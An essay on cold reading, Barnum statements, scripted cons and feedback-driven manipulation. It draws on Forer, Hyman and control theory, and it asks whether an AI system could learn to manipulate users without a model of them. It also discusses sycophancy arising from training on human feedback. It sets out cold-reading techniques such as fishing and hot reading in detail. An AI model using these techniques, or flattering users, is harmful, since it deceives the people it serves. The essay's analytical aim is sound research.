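# Cold Reading, Scripted Cons and Manipulation Guided by Live Feedback

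## What it means to manipulate someone without a model of them

Cold reading uses general statements, observation and a stranger's own reactions to convince the stranger that the cold reader knows about them. Fortune tellers and stage psychics use it, and confidence tricksters and phishing gangs use related methods. All of them often succeed with people they have never met and know almost nothing about. The person they work on is called the target or, in confidence tricks, the mark. These practices raise the question of how much a manipulator needs to know about the target.

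In *Cold Reading*, Hyman (1977) retells a story from the magician John Mulholland, set in the 1930s. A woman of about thirty visited a character reader. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding band, a cheap black dress and shoes of a kind then advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader assumed that she had come about love or money, as most of his female customers did. He guessed from the black dress and the ring that her husband had recently died, and from the jewellery that the couple had been well off. The cheap dress suggested that she no longer was, and the shoes suggested that she now worked on her feet. He concluded that another man had proposed, and that she wanted to accept and escape her poverty but felt guilty about marrying so soon. He told her to go ahead.

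Much of the reader's apparent knowledge came from looking at the widow. But nothing she wore pointed to a second man, so the proposal is harder to explain. He may have guessed it from what tends to trouble young widows, or he may have floated the idea and watched her face; it isn't clear from the story which he did. The story is also a magician's anecdote, retold second-hand, and people rarely retell readings that miss. Hyman, a psychologist, had his own reason to doubt that such knowledge comes from the palm or the cards. He read palms for money in his teens and came to believe in palmistry, until a professional mentalist suggested that he tell clients the opposite of what their lines indicated. He tried this on a few of them, and the readings went down just as well.

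### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers mostly use "manipulation" for influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups more exact accounts into three rough families. They treat manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning, as trickery that leads the target into a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the facts, or as pressure short of force, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. Each family misses some cases. The trickery account leaves out a teenager who openly nags for a phone, and the pressure account leaves out a quiet lie. The widow's reader fits the trickery account well enough, since he amazed her with an insight he did not have.

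Philosophers also disagree about intent. Some accounts require the manipulator to mean to exploit a weakness in the target's decision-making. Marcia Baron requires only that manipulators aim to get someone to do something and are reckless about the means, and they need not be aware of that aim. Michael Klenk emphasizes carelessness about whether the influence shows the target any real reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests these views against the example of a program that tries out variants of a website and keeps those that increase purchases or time spent. Such a program could settle on a design that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen it, although nothing in the program aims at manipulation.

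*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats intent as one of four axes of manipulation, alongside incentive, covertness and harm. In the paper, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Of the formal definitions the paper reviews, one refers to the agent's world model and another requires the system to foresee the result of its action. If manipulation requires intent, intent requires foresight and foresight requires a model, then manipulation without a model is impossible by definition. The idea only makes sense if manipulation is defined without intent, as influence that works by trickery, by pressure or by getting round a person's reasoning, whether or not anyone planned it.

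A system can have an incentive to manipulate people without having a model of them. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. The system may never act on that incentive, because it has too little data or capacity. It may also manipulate someone by accident, without any incentive to do so.

### Four sources of success

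A manipulator who succeeds with a stranger can be drawing on four different things.

A manipulator who has no model of the target can use generic regularities, which are facts that hold for people in general or for some large group. Most people worry about love, money or health at some point, so a cold reader who mentions all three will seldom be wholly wrong.

A fortune teller's clients select themselves before the reading begins. Most want help with a problem, and people who think fortune telling is nonsense don't go, so the clients are not typical of the public. Similarly, a manipulator whose approach would fail with 999 people in 1,000 can still do well if only the thousandth replies.

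A manipulator can also use live feedback, which means adjusting the next move to the person's reactions within the same encounter. If Mulholland's reader did tentatively raise the idea of a proposal and watch what happened, his best line came from live feedback.

The last source is a model of the individual. The cold reader built one in a few seconds from the ring, the dress and the shoes. A fraudster who has bought a target's bank records starts with a much better model.

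Real encounters mix live feedback, knowledge of the individual, selection of the audience, and regularities that hold for nearly everyone, so success alone does not show which of them produced it. Researchers can find out by removing the first three. Giving everybody identical words removes live feedback and knowledge of the individual, and choosing the audience at random removes selection. Any success that remains must come from the regularities.

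### Models of people, and where they sit

"Model" can mean several things. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys how AI programs reason about one another and about people. It defines a model as a function that takes some part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction about the other party, such as their next action, their goals or the class of behaviour they belong to. For actions, the prediction is P(a<sub>j</sub> | H), the probability that agent j takes action a<sub>j</sub> after the history H.

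A model of people in general produces the same output for every client because it uses no information about the particular person, whereas a model of one person changes as H grows. Models of groups lie in between. Some cold readers memorise speeches for different types of client, such as young unmarried women or pensioners, and choose one based only on a glance at the client. Albrecht and Stone describe programs that similarly predict an opponent's class and then play a strategy prepared for that class.

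The other distinction is between explicit and implicit models. *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning* (2013) takes a workable test from the researcher Spronck, used in game development, by which a model is explicit when a specification of the player's attributes "exists separately from the decision-making process". In manipulation, an explicit human model is a separate representation of someone's beliefs, desires or likely responses, which the manipulator consults to choose an action. An implicit human model is information about how people respond that is built into a policy or script, with no separate representation. For example, a telephone script with a prepared answer to each common objection contains a good deal of information about people that its writer put there, though the employee reading it aloud may understand none of it.

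Poker supplies a cleaner case. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an earlier system for two-player Texas hold'em whose designers prepared a portfolio of strategies in advance. During play the system chose among them with a bandit algorithm, a procedure that keeps trying the options and shifts towards those that have paid best so far. Nowhere does such a system have to work out what the opponent's strategy is. Yet after some hundreds of hands, its leaning towards one strategy does carry information about this opponent, so it has an implicit model of an individual. The two distinctions cut across each other:

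| | People in general | This person |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | Survey figures on what troubles people at each age | A file of notes on one target |
| Implicit model | A script with stock answers to common objections | A leaning towards whatever has worked on this opponent so far |

A manipulator "without a model" could therefore lack any of four things, and one who lacks all four is very different from one who lacks only the file of notes.

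### Feedback within an encounter and across many

A feedback channel is any route by which a target's reactions reach the manipulator and can change what it does next, such as a face across a table or a count of clicks. Live feedback uses the channel within a single encounter, while learning across targets uses results from earlier people to change the approach to later ones. If the website program shows each visitor one fixed page, it only learns across targets, because a visitor's behavior can change the page for later visitors but not during their own visit.

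A system can combine prior training with live feedback. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, trained a program against many different opponents in two poker games and a simple soccer game so that it could adapt to an unfamiliar opponent within a few interactions. In effect, the program learned from its earlier opponents how to use live feedback. An experienced fortune teller presumably does something similar. She has learned from years of customers which reactions to look for, and she uses that knowledge on someone she met five minutes ago.

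### Open loops, closed loops and the thermostat

Control engineers call a system closed-loop or open-loop depending on whether it uses feedback. *Introduction*, on FBSwiki, the online companion to a control textbook, says two systems form a closed loop when they are connected in a cycle, so that each influences the other. If the cycle is broken, the loop is open. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it runs from six until eight whatever the temperature of the house. A fixed message is also open-loop, since the recipient's reaction cannot change it. In a closed-loop conversation, each move depends on the last reaction. Whether a loop is open or closed can also depend on where one draws it. A sender who rewrites a mass mailing every week according to the replies has an open loop with each recipient but a closed loop with the population.

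A simple thermostat might switch the heater on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. The rule includes nothing about the size of the room, the thickness of the walls or the weather. If somebody opens a window, the boiler on a timer delivers the same heat as before and the room goes cold, while the thermostat keeps its heater on for longer. The same thermostat will also work in the house next door. Feedback makes up for what the designer did not know, because the correction depends on the measured gap between the actual and the desired temperature. FBSwiki lists instability and sensor noise among the drawbacks of feedback. A thermostat mounted above a radiator leaves the room cold, and similarly, a cold reader who mistakes politeness for agreement will continue with a wrong guess.

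Does the thermostat really work without a model of the room? Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the 1970 proof covers only some good regulators, those that are not needlessly complex, and they prove a different theorem that covers all of them. It runs as follows. Let x be a state of the regulator and y a state of its surroundings, and let G be the set of pairs (x, y) that count as success. The regulator is good if there is some non-empty set R of pairs inside G that the combined system, once in it, never leaves. An observer can then read each regulator state as a belief about the surroundings,

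ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ R },

and these beliefs update consistently as new sensor readings come in. So one can interpret every good regulator as having a model.

A system can pass the test with a trivial model. A doorstop passes, but it has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every witness. Likewise, if a thermostat's only states are "heating" and "not heating", an observer can attribute at most two different beliefs about the room to it, however complicated the room is.

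*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) defines a regulator's model of the world in terms of information. Let K(W) be the length of the shortest program that generates the world W, and K(W | R) the length of the shortest one when the regulator R, meaning the device itself, is already given. The regulator contains a model to the extent that K(W | R) is smaller than K(W). For an on/off thermostat, the difference is positive but very small. Its rule encodes that heating raises the temperature, that rooms warm and cool slowly, and that the desired temperature mostly stays the same. That is enough to keep the temperature within a band. Holding it exactly at the set value would, on standard control theory, require a richer internal model, but most manipulators need only the looser kind of control.

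A thermostat regulates a room's temperature with no explicit representation of the room's physics and only a tiny implicit one, which must include the direction of the heater's effect. If it is wired backwards, so that the heater comes on when the room is too warm, feedback drives the temperature the wrong way. Similarly, a cold reader can start with no facts about the woman in front of him, but he has to know which reactions mean that he is getting closer, and that is knowledge about people in general.

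Manipulating a person is harder than regulating a room's temperature. A thermostat measures one number and controls one switch. A human target may become suspicious, lie, react to something other than the manipulator's last remark, or leave after a single bad guess. Only evidence from actual encounters can show how well a method as simple as the thermostat's works on people.

The question matters for AI because some researchers want to build systems that know little about humans. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, call for more work on such designs, partly because a good psychological model makes it much easier to manipulate people. If people's reactions can substitute for that model, a system that knows little about people might still learn to manipulate them through whatever channel connects it to its users.

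## Statements that fit almost anyone

The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept a general description as specifically true of themselves. It is the clearest example of how a reading can succeed with a stranger without feedback or any knowledge of the person. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) traces the name to the circus owner P. T. Barnum, whose formula was to have a little something for everybody. *Psychological Characteristics of Children of Alcoholics* recounts that the psychologist Paul Meehl applied the name in 1956 to descriptions so vague, two-sided, flattering or common that people could not reject them. For instance, "you are generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times" covers both possibilities, and a cold reader who tells a student that studying is not always easy will seldom be wrong.

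*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) reports the experiment that most later ones copy. Forer told his introductory psychology class about a questionnaire of his own, the Diagnostic Interest Blank, and the students asked to take it. Thirty-nine did. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of their 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. He used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart so that they couldn't read each other's copies.

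The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen gave it 5, eighteen gave it 4, four gave it 3 and one gave it 2, for a mean of 4.26. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

Because every student received the same sketch, live feedback and knowledge of the individual can't explain why they accepted it. Selection is harder to rule out, because these were psychology students who had asked for the test and got it from their own teacher. Most later experiments also used students, but Dickson and Kelly cite one in which industrial supervisors and personnel managers accepted such sketches as readily as students did, and another in which trainee psychiatrists endorsed fewer of the statements than undergraduates did.

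Forer also asked the students to rate the questionnaire itself, and 38 of the 39 gave it 4 or 5. The least impressed student accepted only five of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. The number of statements a student accepted was not significantly related to their rating of the questionnaire. Apparently, students needed only a modest number of accurate statements to trust the method as a whole. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reported a similar result among 2,269 psychology students who took a fake test online. Of these, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists.

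### The arithmetic of common truths

Suppose that a reader makes five statements, each true of 80% of people, and that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the others. The chance that at least four of them fit a randomly chosen listener is

5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.2 + 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.41 + 0.33 = 0.74.

So the cold reader gets four or five statements right about 74% of the time without looking at the listener. If each statement were true of only 10% of people, this would happen about once in 2,200 attempts, and a listener who thinks the statements are that rarely true has good reason to be amazed.

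Real statements are correlated. For example, someone who is self-critical probably also doubts her decisions. This correlation leaves the average number of hits at four, but makes both runs of five hits and bad misses more common.

Forer's results come close to the example. His students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements on average, or 78%. Acceptance varied widely by statement, as 38 students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. Only two students accepted all 13 statements, so at least 14 of the 16 who gave the sketch a perfect rating had rejected or doubted something in it. Forer thought they had disregarded their own evidence, and the result suggests that listeners forgive a few misses.

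The writer of a personality sketch that fits almost anyone needs to know what most people will say about themselves. Forer didn't need to know this because he copied from an astrology book, which already contained an implicit model of people in general.

### True, but not specific

A listener may accept a false statement, or she may accept a true one but wrongly suppose that it sets her apart from other people. The second error seems to account for most of the Barnum effect. Dickson and Kelly object to the common view that people accept these personality sketches because they are gullible or lack insight into themselves. Many of the statements are true, and a person who agrees that she is sometimes self-critical has not made a mistake by agreeing. People are often quite good at rejecting specific falsehoods. Few would agree, for example, that they have one brown eye and one grey.

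An experiment from the 1950s by Hyman and his students separates the two errors. They gave a group of students much the same sketch as Forer's. Half believed it came from an astrologer, and half believed it came from a new test, the "Harvard Basic Personality Profile". Both groups rated the individual statements as generally true of themselves, with no difference between them, but the test group rated the sketch as a whole significantly higher. In conversation, the test group called it a highly accurate and unique account of themselves, whereas the astrology group said the statements were so general that they would fit anyone.

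According to Forer, an intelligent person can think a common trait is rare because people know their own doubts and weaknesses from the inside but don't notice them in others, so they have nothing to compare themselves with. A second experiment by Hyman relied on this tendency. The experimenters collected statements that at least 80% of Harvard students endorsed as true of themselves. Another group of Harvard students then sorted the statements by whether they were desirable or undesirable, and by whether they were general or true of only a few students. When these students sorted a statement as true of only a few, they had badly underestimated how many students endorsed it.

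Hyman could then write sketches with different mixtures of statements. The most acceptable sketches had about 75% desirable statements that seemed specific and about 25% undesirable statements that seemed general. The undesirable statements apparently made the whole sketch plausible, and people accepted a fault more easily if they thought others shared it. Hyman gives no sample sizes or ratings for this experiment, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. The method is more interesting than the proportions because it needs only two surveys, one of what people think of themselves and one of what they think of everybody else.

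People can tell a statement that is true of most people from one that is specific to them if somebody asks them to. The psychologist Roger Greene, whose work Dickson and Kelly review, asked students whether a general personality sketch described them uniquely. They said it was accurate but would fit their classmates equally well. But when other experimenters asked people to rate a sketch once for themselves and once for people in general, they thought it fitted themselves better. Dickson and Kelly suggest that Greene's question may itself have prompted students to make the distinction. If so, a simple question can weaken the illusion, but a fortune teller has no reason to ask it.

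People can also mistake statements that fit almost anyone for a description of a particular group. Clinical and popular books credit adult children of alcoholics with a distinctive set of personality traits, and many of these people recognise themselves in the description. *Psychological Characteristics of Children of Alcoholics* reports that research does not show that, as a group, they differ much in personality from other people. It suggests that they may recognise themselves because the descriptions consist of Barnum statements.

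### Claimed and actual tailoring

If the illusion lies in thinking that a description is specific to oneself, telling people that it is specific to them should strengthen the illusion. C. R. Snyder and his colleagues at the University of Kansas tested this by varying what they told subjects about a sketch's origin. Subjects typically rated the sketch between 3 (average) and 4 (good) on a five-point scale when told it was generally true of all people, and around 4.5 when told it was written for them personally.

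In a related experiment, the sketch supposedly came from an astrologer. People who heard that it was generally true of everyone rated it 3.24 on average, on a scale that ends at 5. Those who had given the year and month of their birth rated it 3.76, and those who had also given the day rated it 4.38. Both *Valuing the Irrational* and SciTechDaily report these figures. The online reprint of Hyman's article has 4.98 for the last group, which is almost certainly a misprint, since about 49 in every 50 people would have had to give the top mark.

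Unlike the others, members of the first group had supplied no birth details and had been told that the sketch was general. The comparison between the second and third groups is cleaner because both thought they were reading a personal horoscope. The extra information, which nobody used, raised ratings by about 0.6 of a point.

Most later experiments also found that a "for you" label raises acceptance. Dickson and Kelly found two that detected no significant effect, although their results mostly leaned the same way. The evidence that the reader's prestige matters is weaker. Hyman holds that people accept a sketch more readily from someone who seems to know what he is doing. But in most of the experiments Dickson and Kelly review, acceptance did not differ significantly whether the supposed author was a psychologist, a student or a computer. Status mattered mainly for unfavourable sketches,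 which people accepted more readily from someone of high status. The Center for Inquiry (1991) adds that the effect appears whether the sketch is supposedly based on palmistry, handwriting, Tarot cards or a standard psychological test. Presenting a sketch as personal therefore seems to raise acceptance more than presenting it as scientific.

In 1955 Norman Sundberg tested whether students could tell a real personality description of themselves from a fake one. He gave 44 students the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long and carefully standardised questionnaire, and two psychologists experienced with the test wrote a description of each student from the answers. Each student then saw this description beside a fake one and chose the one that described them better. Twenty-six of the 44, or 59%, chose the fake.

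Hyman concludes from this that general statements have more persuasive appeal than the best efforts of trained psychologists. A vote of 26 out of 44 for the fake description is too weak to support that. If the students had all tossed coins, the fake would have won at least 26 votes about one time in seven. It is safer to conclude that they couldn't reliably recognise the description based on their own answers.

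A later study by Harris and Greene gives Hyman's view somewhat better support. Dickson and Kelly report that students in that study rated general feedback as significantly more accurate than feedback from a genuine personality test, but also as less individual. Specific feedback can be wrong, or can be right about something the student would rather not hear, and general feedback avoids both risks. People do notice real tailoring, though. Greene and his colleagues found that students could tell their true test profile from one with the scores reversed, although the effect in second-year students was small. More recently, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) rated truly personalised AI conversations as more personalised than a control.

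### How the listener supplies the meaning

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel used random answers instead of statements that fit almost anyone. In Hyman's account, Garfinkel's subjects believed that a psychiatry department was trying out new ways of advising people. Each described the background to a serious personal problem and then put questions to a "counsellor" in the next room, who could answer only yes or no and paused for a suitable time before each reply. The answers followed a sequence set in advance from a table of random numbers, so they had nothing to do with the questions. The typical subject was still sure that the counsellor had fully understood the problem and was giving sound, helpful advice.

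Despite the back-and-forth, the loop was open, because only the subject adjusted to the other's replies. Suppose a student asks whether she should change her degree, and the answer is no. She then asks whether she should carry on until graduation, and the answer is no again. She may decide that the counsellor is recommending a year off, a sensible suggestion that is entirely her own. The advice she takes away is as specific as her questions, which contain a great deal of information about her situation, while the random answers contain none. Hyman gives no figures for the experiment and mentions no comparison group with a counsellor who answered honestly, so it is better evidence that people can find sense in random answers than of how often they do.

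Hyman (2012), in *Manual for Cold Reading Workshop*, argues that in all communication, words only narrow down the possible meanings, and the listener settles on one by using the context and what she knows of the speaker. His 1977 article illustrates the point with an experiment by Solomon Asch, who showed people a sentence in praise of "a little rebellion". Those who correctly thought that Thomas Jefferson had written it took "rebellion" to mean minor agitation, while those who thought that Lenin had written it took it to mean violent revolution. Both groups were reasonable to interpret the sentence in light of what they believed about its author. A client who believes that a palm reader has insight into her life applies the same skill to remarks that have no particular meaning behind them.

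This also helps explain why quite specific statements can succeed. The palmistry books Hyman used as a teenager claimed that a break one-third of the way along the head line meant a serious condition of the head or brain at around age 30. He recalls that clients confirmed such things surprisingly often, though he kept no count. The claim is easier to satisfy than it looks, because a concussion would count, and migraines or a bad year of depression might too, whether at 27 or 34.

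A cooperative listener therefore makes hits more likely than calculated above. If generous interpretation raises each statement's chance of fitting from 80% to 90%, the chance of at least four hits in five rises from 74% to 92%.

A personality description may even change the person it describes. Dickson and Kelly cite an experiment in which some people read an astrological profile that called them dominant and fond of change, while others read one that said the opposite. On a personality questionnaire afterwards, the first group rated themselves significantly higher on those traits. It is unclear whether they also behaved differently.

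### Recent replications and predictions from an AI

Forer's result still holds in classrooms. Psychology undergraduates in *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* rated a Barnum description over 80 out of 100 on average. In *Cognitive Mechanisms of the Barnum Effect in Personality Tests*, Gao and Qi (2025) had 79 Chinese students fill in a Myers-Briggs questionnaire, a popular test that sorts people into 16 types. The students all received the same description as their result, and on average they rated its accuracy 7.46 out of 10.

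Gao and Qi also found a strong correlation (r = 0.78) between these ratings and belief in personality tests, and they conclude that prior trust drives the effect. But the students reported their belief after reading the description, when they also rated it, so the correlation can't show whether the trust came first. A flattering, apparently accurate result could have raised their opinion of personality tests, much as Forer's sketch led his students to credit his questionnaire.

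Most experiments that Dickson and Kelly review found that people accept favourable sketches more readily than unfavourable ones. This may be partly because favourable statements are true of more people, or at least more people sincerely believe them of themselves, so changing the tone of a sketch usually also changes its base rate.

Pataranutaporn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Validation Effect in LLMs*, tested for the same preference when the source is a chatbot. Their 238 participants answered questions about astrology and personality, played a simulated investment game, and then read predictions about their future investments that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made up the predictions in advance, giving half of the participants good news and half bad. Those who got good news rated the predictions as 36% more valid, 27% more reliable and 22% more useful than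 those who got bad news. They also rated them as 42% more personalised, although neither set was personalised.

The experiment shows that good news from a supposed AI feels more personal than bad news does. Since no AI wrote the predictions, it can't show whether a language model would write better Barnum statements than an astrologer. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), an earlier version of this research, compares the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, which training on human feedback can encourage. Something similar can happen to human practitioners. Dickson and Kelly note that clients' praise may reward clinicians for vague, general interpretations, even more than for accurate, specific ones. A clinician who learns from this praise across clients could drift towards Barnum statements without intending to mislead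 anyone.

### A high rating is not a payment

Almost all of this evidence consists of ratings on a scale. Forer's students didn't have to hand over money or change their plans to give a sketch 5 out of 5, and their memory of the rating was also unreliable. Three weeks later, when they knew about the trick, Forer asked 32 of them to write down the ratings they remembered giving. Sixteen had called the sketch perfect, but only eight remembered doing so.

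If a convincing sketch helps a fortune teller make money, the most likely reason is that it builds trust. In several experiments in Dickson and Kelly's review, people had more faith in both the test and the tester after receiving feedback. That would help a fortune teller who wanted to sell something, but the participants only rated their faith. The 77% of psychology students who said they would use a fake test came a little closer to action, but they were only stating an intention.

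Research on AI advice and charity appeals suggests that people's ratings are a poor guide to their behaviour. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), fitting an AI's advice to the person's context changed decisions but barely changed most ratings of the AI. In one study in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones, although readers rated the human-written personalised appeals as no more persuasive than the generic ones. Falsely personalised appeals did worse than generic ones, so pretending to tailor an appeal can backfire when the details don't match the person.

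A Barnum sketch avoids that danger because it contains hardly any details, but this also leaves the fortune teller with nothing specific to sell. A client who agrees that she has doubts about her decisions has not yet revealed whether they concern a marriage, a job or a sick parent, so a fortune teller who wants to find out has to start fishing for information.

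## How a cold reader uses the client's reactions

A cold reader starts with guesses that fit a whole class of people, then uses the client's reactions to work towards her particular problem. In Hyman's account, the client herself supplies most of what the reader knows by the end.

### Hyman's method

The reader begins assessing the client as she comes in, estimating what her clothes cost, looking at her hands and posture, and listening to her grammar. He uses these details to place her in a rough social category. Hyman advises cold readers to study opinion polls and statistical abstracts to learn what people in each category tend to want and worry about. A reader who can work out a client's age, schooling, home region and parents' religion can predict many of her opinions and how she probably votes.

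Hyman assumes that clients, apart from curiosity seekers and troublemakers, come about love, money or health, so the reader then opens with these topics in general terms. He watches the client's eye movements, pupils and other small bodily changes to judge whether he is on the right track. A palmist can also feel reactions in the client's hand. This uses the same principle as muscle reading, the stage art of following someone's slight involuntary movements.

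When a topic seems to interest the client, the reader starts fishing, which means getting her to talk about herself. He phrases a guess as a question and waits. If she reacts well, he repeats the guess as a firm statement. Often she answers the question and adds details, which give him material for more statements. *An Overview of Cold Reading Strategies*, by Roe and Roxburgh, describes a less obvious version, in which the reader asks about one subject while seeming to talk about another. A remark about a recent illness in the family sounds like a claim about health. But if the client mentions a husband or a daughter in reply, the reader has learned something about her household, and he can bring it up after the conversation has moved on.

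In the last step, the reader tells the client what she has already disclosed and presents it as insight. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reader whose client did 75% of the talking. When he questioned the client afterwards, she "vehemently insisted" that she had not said a single word, and she praised the reader for telling her things she had said herself.

Research on what clients remember is thinner than the manuals suggest. For example, Roe and Roxburgh found virtually no experimental evidence for many writers' claim that clients remember a reader's hits and forget the misses. Forgetting that one has spoken is a different lapse. It may be common, but one client's tea-leaf reading can't show how common.

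Hyman considers it most important to secure the client's cooperation in advance. The reader tells the client that he may not find the right words and that she must interpret what he says in light of her own life. If a statement doesn't fit, she is then partly to blame. She also searches her memory for something that does fit, and may say it aloud.

Most descriptions of how cold readers use reactions come from people who perform or teach cold reading. Roe and Roxburgh instead filmed a semi-retired performer, whom they call Michael Anderson, giving readings to three women. That afternoon he went through the footage with the researchers and explained what he had been doing. When one client reacted poorly to his mention of a holiday, he reduced it to a day out with friends. Another client showed great interest in the same topic, so he expanded the holiday into a journey to India or Egypt. Two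 of the three readings were very well received. The readings show a practised reader adjusting his statements to his clients' reactions, but three are too few to measure how much the adjustments helped.

### Cold, warm and hot reading

Roe and Roxburgh speak of "true" cold reading only when the reader uses the client's non-verbal reactions to choose between lines he already has in mind. When he draws on what the client says, they call it warm reading. Most writers, including Hyman, treat both as parts of cold reading.

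Hot reading uses facts the reader gathered beforehand. He might look the client up in a directory, or have an assistant go through the coat she left in the waiting room. One manual lists 11 pieces of information a reader can get from a cheque if the client pays in advance. Mediums have also exchanged files, which they called "poetry", on their regular customers. Search engines and social media have made this research much easier.

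A hot reader has an explicit model of the client before the session starts and needs no feedback to build it. To the client, though, hot and cold reading can look identical. If a reader names the client's late brother, the reader may have found the name online or got the client to reveal it twenty minutes earlier, and the client would struggle to tell which.

### How much a reaction is worth

Information theory gives a rough idea of how quickly a reader could find a client's problem. Hyman analysed 18 hours of recordings of Christian Dion, an English psychic who gave readings on the radio, and found that Dion kept returning to eight areas: romance, career, the organisation of the client's life, moving overseas, travel, legal or financial matters, pregnancy and health.

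Suppose a client has one of these eight concerns on her mind, and all are equally likely. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so identifying her concern takes log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. A clear yes or no gives at most 1 bit. Three clear answers are enough if each question halves the possibilities, from eight to four, then to two, then to one.

A facial expression is less clear than a spoken answer. If the reader misreads one reaction in five, each reaction gives him at most

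1 + 0.8 log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 + 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits.

He then needs an average of 3 / 0.28 ≈ 11 reactions instead of 3. Even then he can't be certain, because he could always misread several reactions in a row. The table shows how well he would do if he kept to the same three questions and used a simple rule to decide when to move on from each.

| Rule for each question | Average number of reactions | Chance of finding the right concern |
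|---|---|---|
| Take the first reaction at face value | 3 | 51% |
| Continue until one answer leads by two | about 9 | 83% |
| Continue until one answer leads by three | about 15 | 95% |

The reader can return to a subject from another angle instead of repeating himself word for word. But the calculation assumes that each misreading is independent of the last. A client who nods out of politeness will probably nod again, so more reactions won't help. Some readers guard against this by opening with small talk questions they already know the answers to, so they can see how this client reacts when the answer is yes.

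Knowing which concerns are common reduces the number of reactions the reader needs. Suppose that half of all clients come about romance, a quarter about career, an eighth about health, a sixteenth about legal or financial matters, and one in 64 about each of the other four concerns. If the reader asks about them in that order, he needs an average of 2 bits of information instead of 3, which means two clear answers or about seven of the unreliable reactions. These frequencies are invented, but the client's age would similarly make some concerns more likely than others. According to one manual that Roe and Roxburgh quote, people worry most about relationships until about 25, about jobs, money and the home until their mid-thirties, and about their own health from about 45.

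A reader learns far more from what the client says than from her facial expressions. Hyman suggests that he tell her time is short and ask which line of her palm to begin with: love, work and money, personal problems, or health. Her choice among the four gives him up to 2 bits, and he is unlikely to misread it. If she then mentions her brother's name, and it is one of 128 equally common names, he gains 7 bits, as much as from 25 of the unreliable reactions. This supports Roe and Roxburgh's suspicion that manuals overstate the practical value of subtle cues such as breathing patterns.

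A reader who mentions all eight concerns in turn needs no feedback, because the client may attach importance to her own concern and pass over the other seven. But he doesn't learn which one is hers, so he can't say anything more specific about it.

### Whether the reader lacks a model

In Mulholland's story of the widow, the man manipulating her had a detailed model of her within minutes, though she was a stranger. It came mostly from her clothes and jewellery, not from her reactions. This was an explicit model of an individual, separate from the advice he gave, because he could also have used it to guess that she worried about the rent or to sell her a loan.

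The reader with eight possible concerns also builds a model of the client, though a much less detailed one. After nine or ten reactions, he has a probability for each concern, given everything the client has done so far. In his manual, Hyman recommends a more detailed model, in which the reader arranges what he has gathered into a story with the client as its protagonist. The story covers her present concerns, the events that led to them, what prevents her from solving them, the coming year and the more distant future. Hyman likens the reader to the ghostwriter of a celebrity's autobiography. In all of these cases, the reader uses feedback and observation to build a model of the client rather than to do without one.

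Readers can sometimes please people with much less information. For a British documentary broadcast in 1990, Hyman gave readings to callers on a radio station in Buffalo, New York, which introduced him as Mr X, a world-renowned psychic. He was nervous because he couldn't see the callers' faces or clothes, yet every caller rated him extremely accurate. The first caller, Julie, sounded cheerful, and there was a baby in the background. He told her, among other things, that she had felt restricted and that a new opportunity was opening up. She called this remarkably accurate but said the opportunity was her husband's. The host replied that they were a family, and she agreed.

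The callers rated their readings live on air, speaking to a host who had just praised the psychic, so their ratings are weak evidence of how good the readings were. Still, Hyman apparently satisfied them with general statements, with only their voices and an occasional yes to go on. He writes in the manual that neither observation nor feedback is essential to what people call cold reading.

How much a reader needs to know about a client depends on what he wants from her. General remarks can earn a compliment. But to tell a widow to go ahead and marry, he has to find out, or guess, that somebody has proposed. He also has to know what she wants to hear, which may matter more than being right. A fortune teller predicted twins for one of Freud's patients. She never had children, yet years later she still spoke glowingly of the fortune teller. Freud concluded that the fortune teller had sensed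 how badly she wanted children.

### Tests that hide the sitter

Mediums claim to pass on messages from the dead, and researchers call their client the sitter. If a medium's accuracy depends on live feedback, it should disappear when the medium can neither see nor hear the sitter. Some researchers have sent a proxy who lacked the relevant knowledge in place of the person who had it. Psi Encyclopedia's *Gladys Osborne Leonard* describes such sittings with Leonard, a British medium whom investigators studied in the 1920s and 1930s. They used proxies to prevent telepathy, but this also cuts off ordinary feedback, because a proxy can't react to facts she doesn't know.

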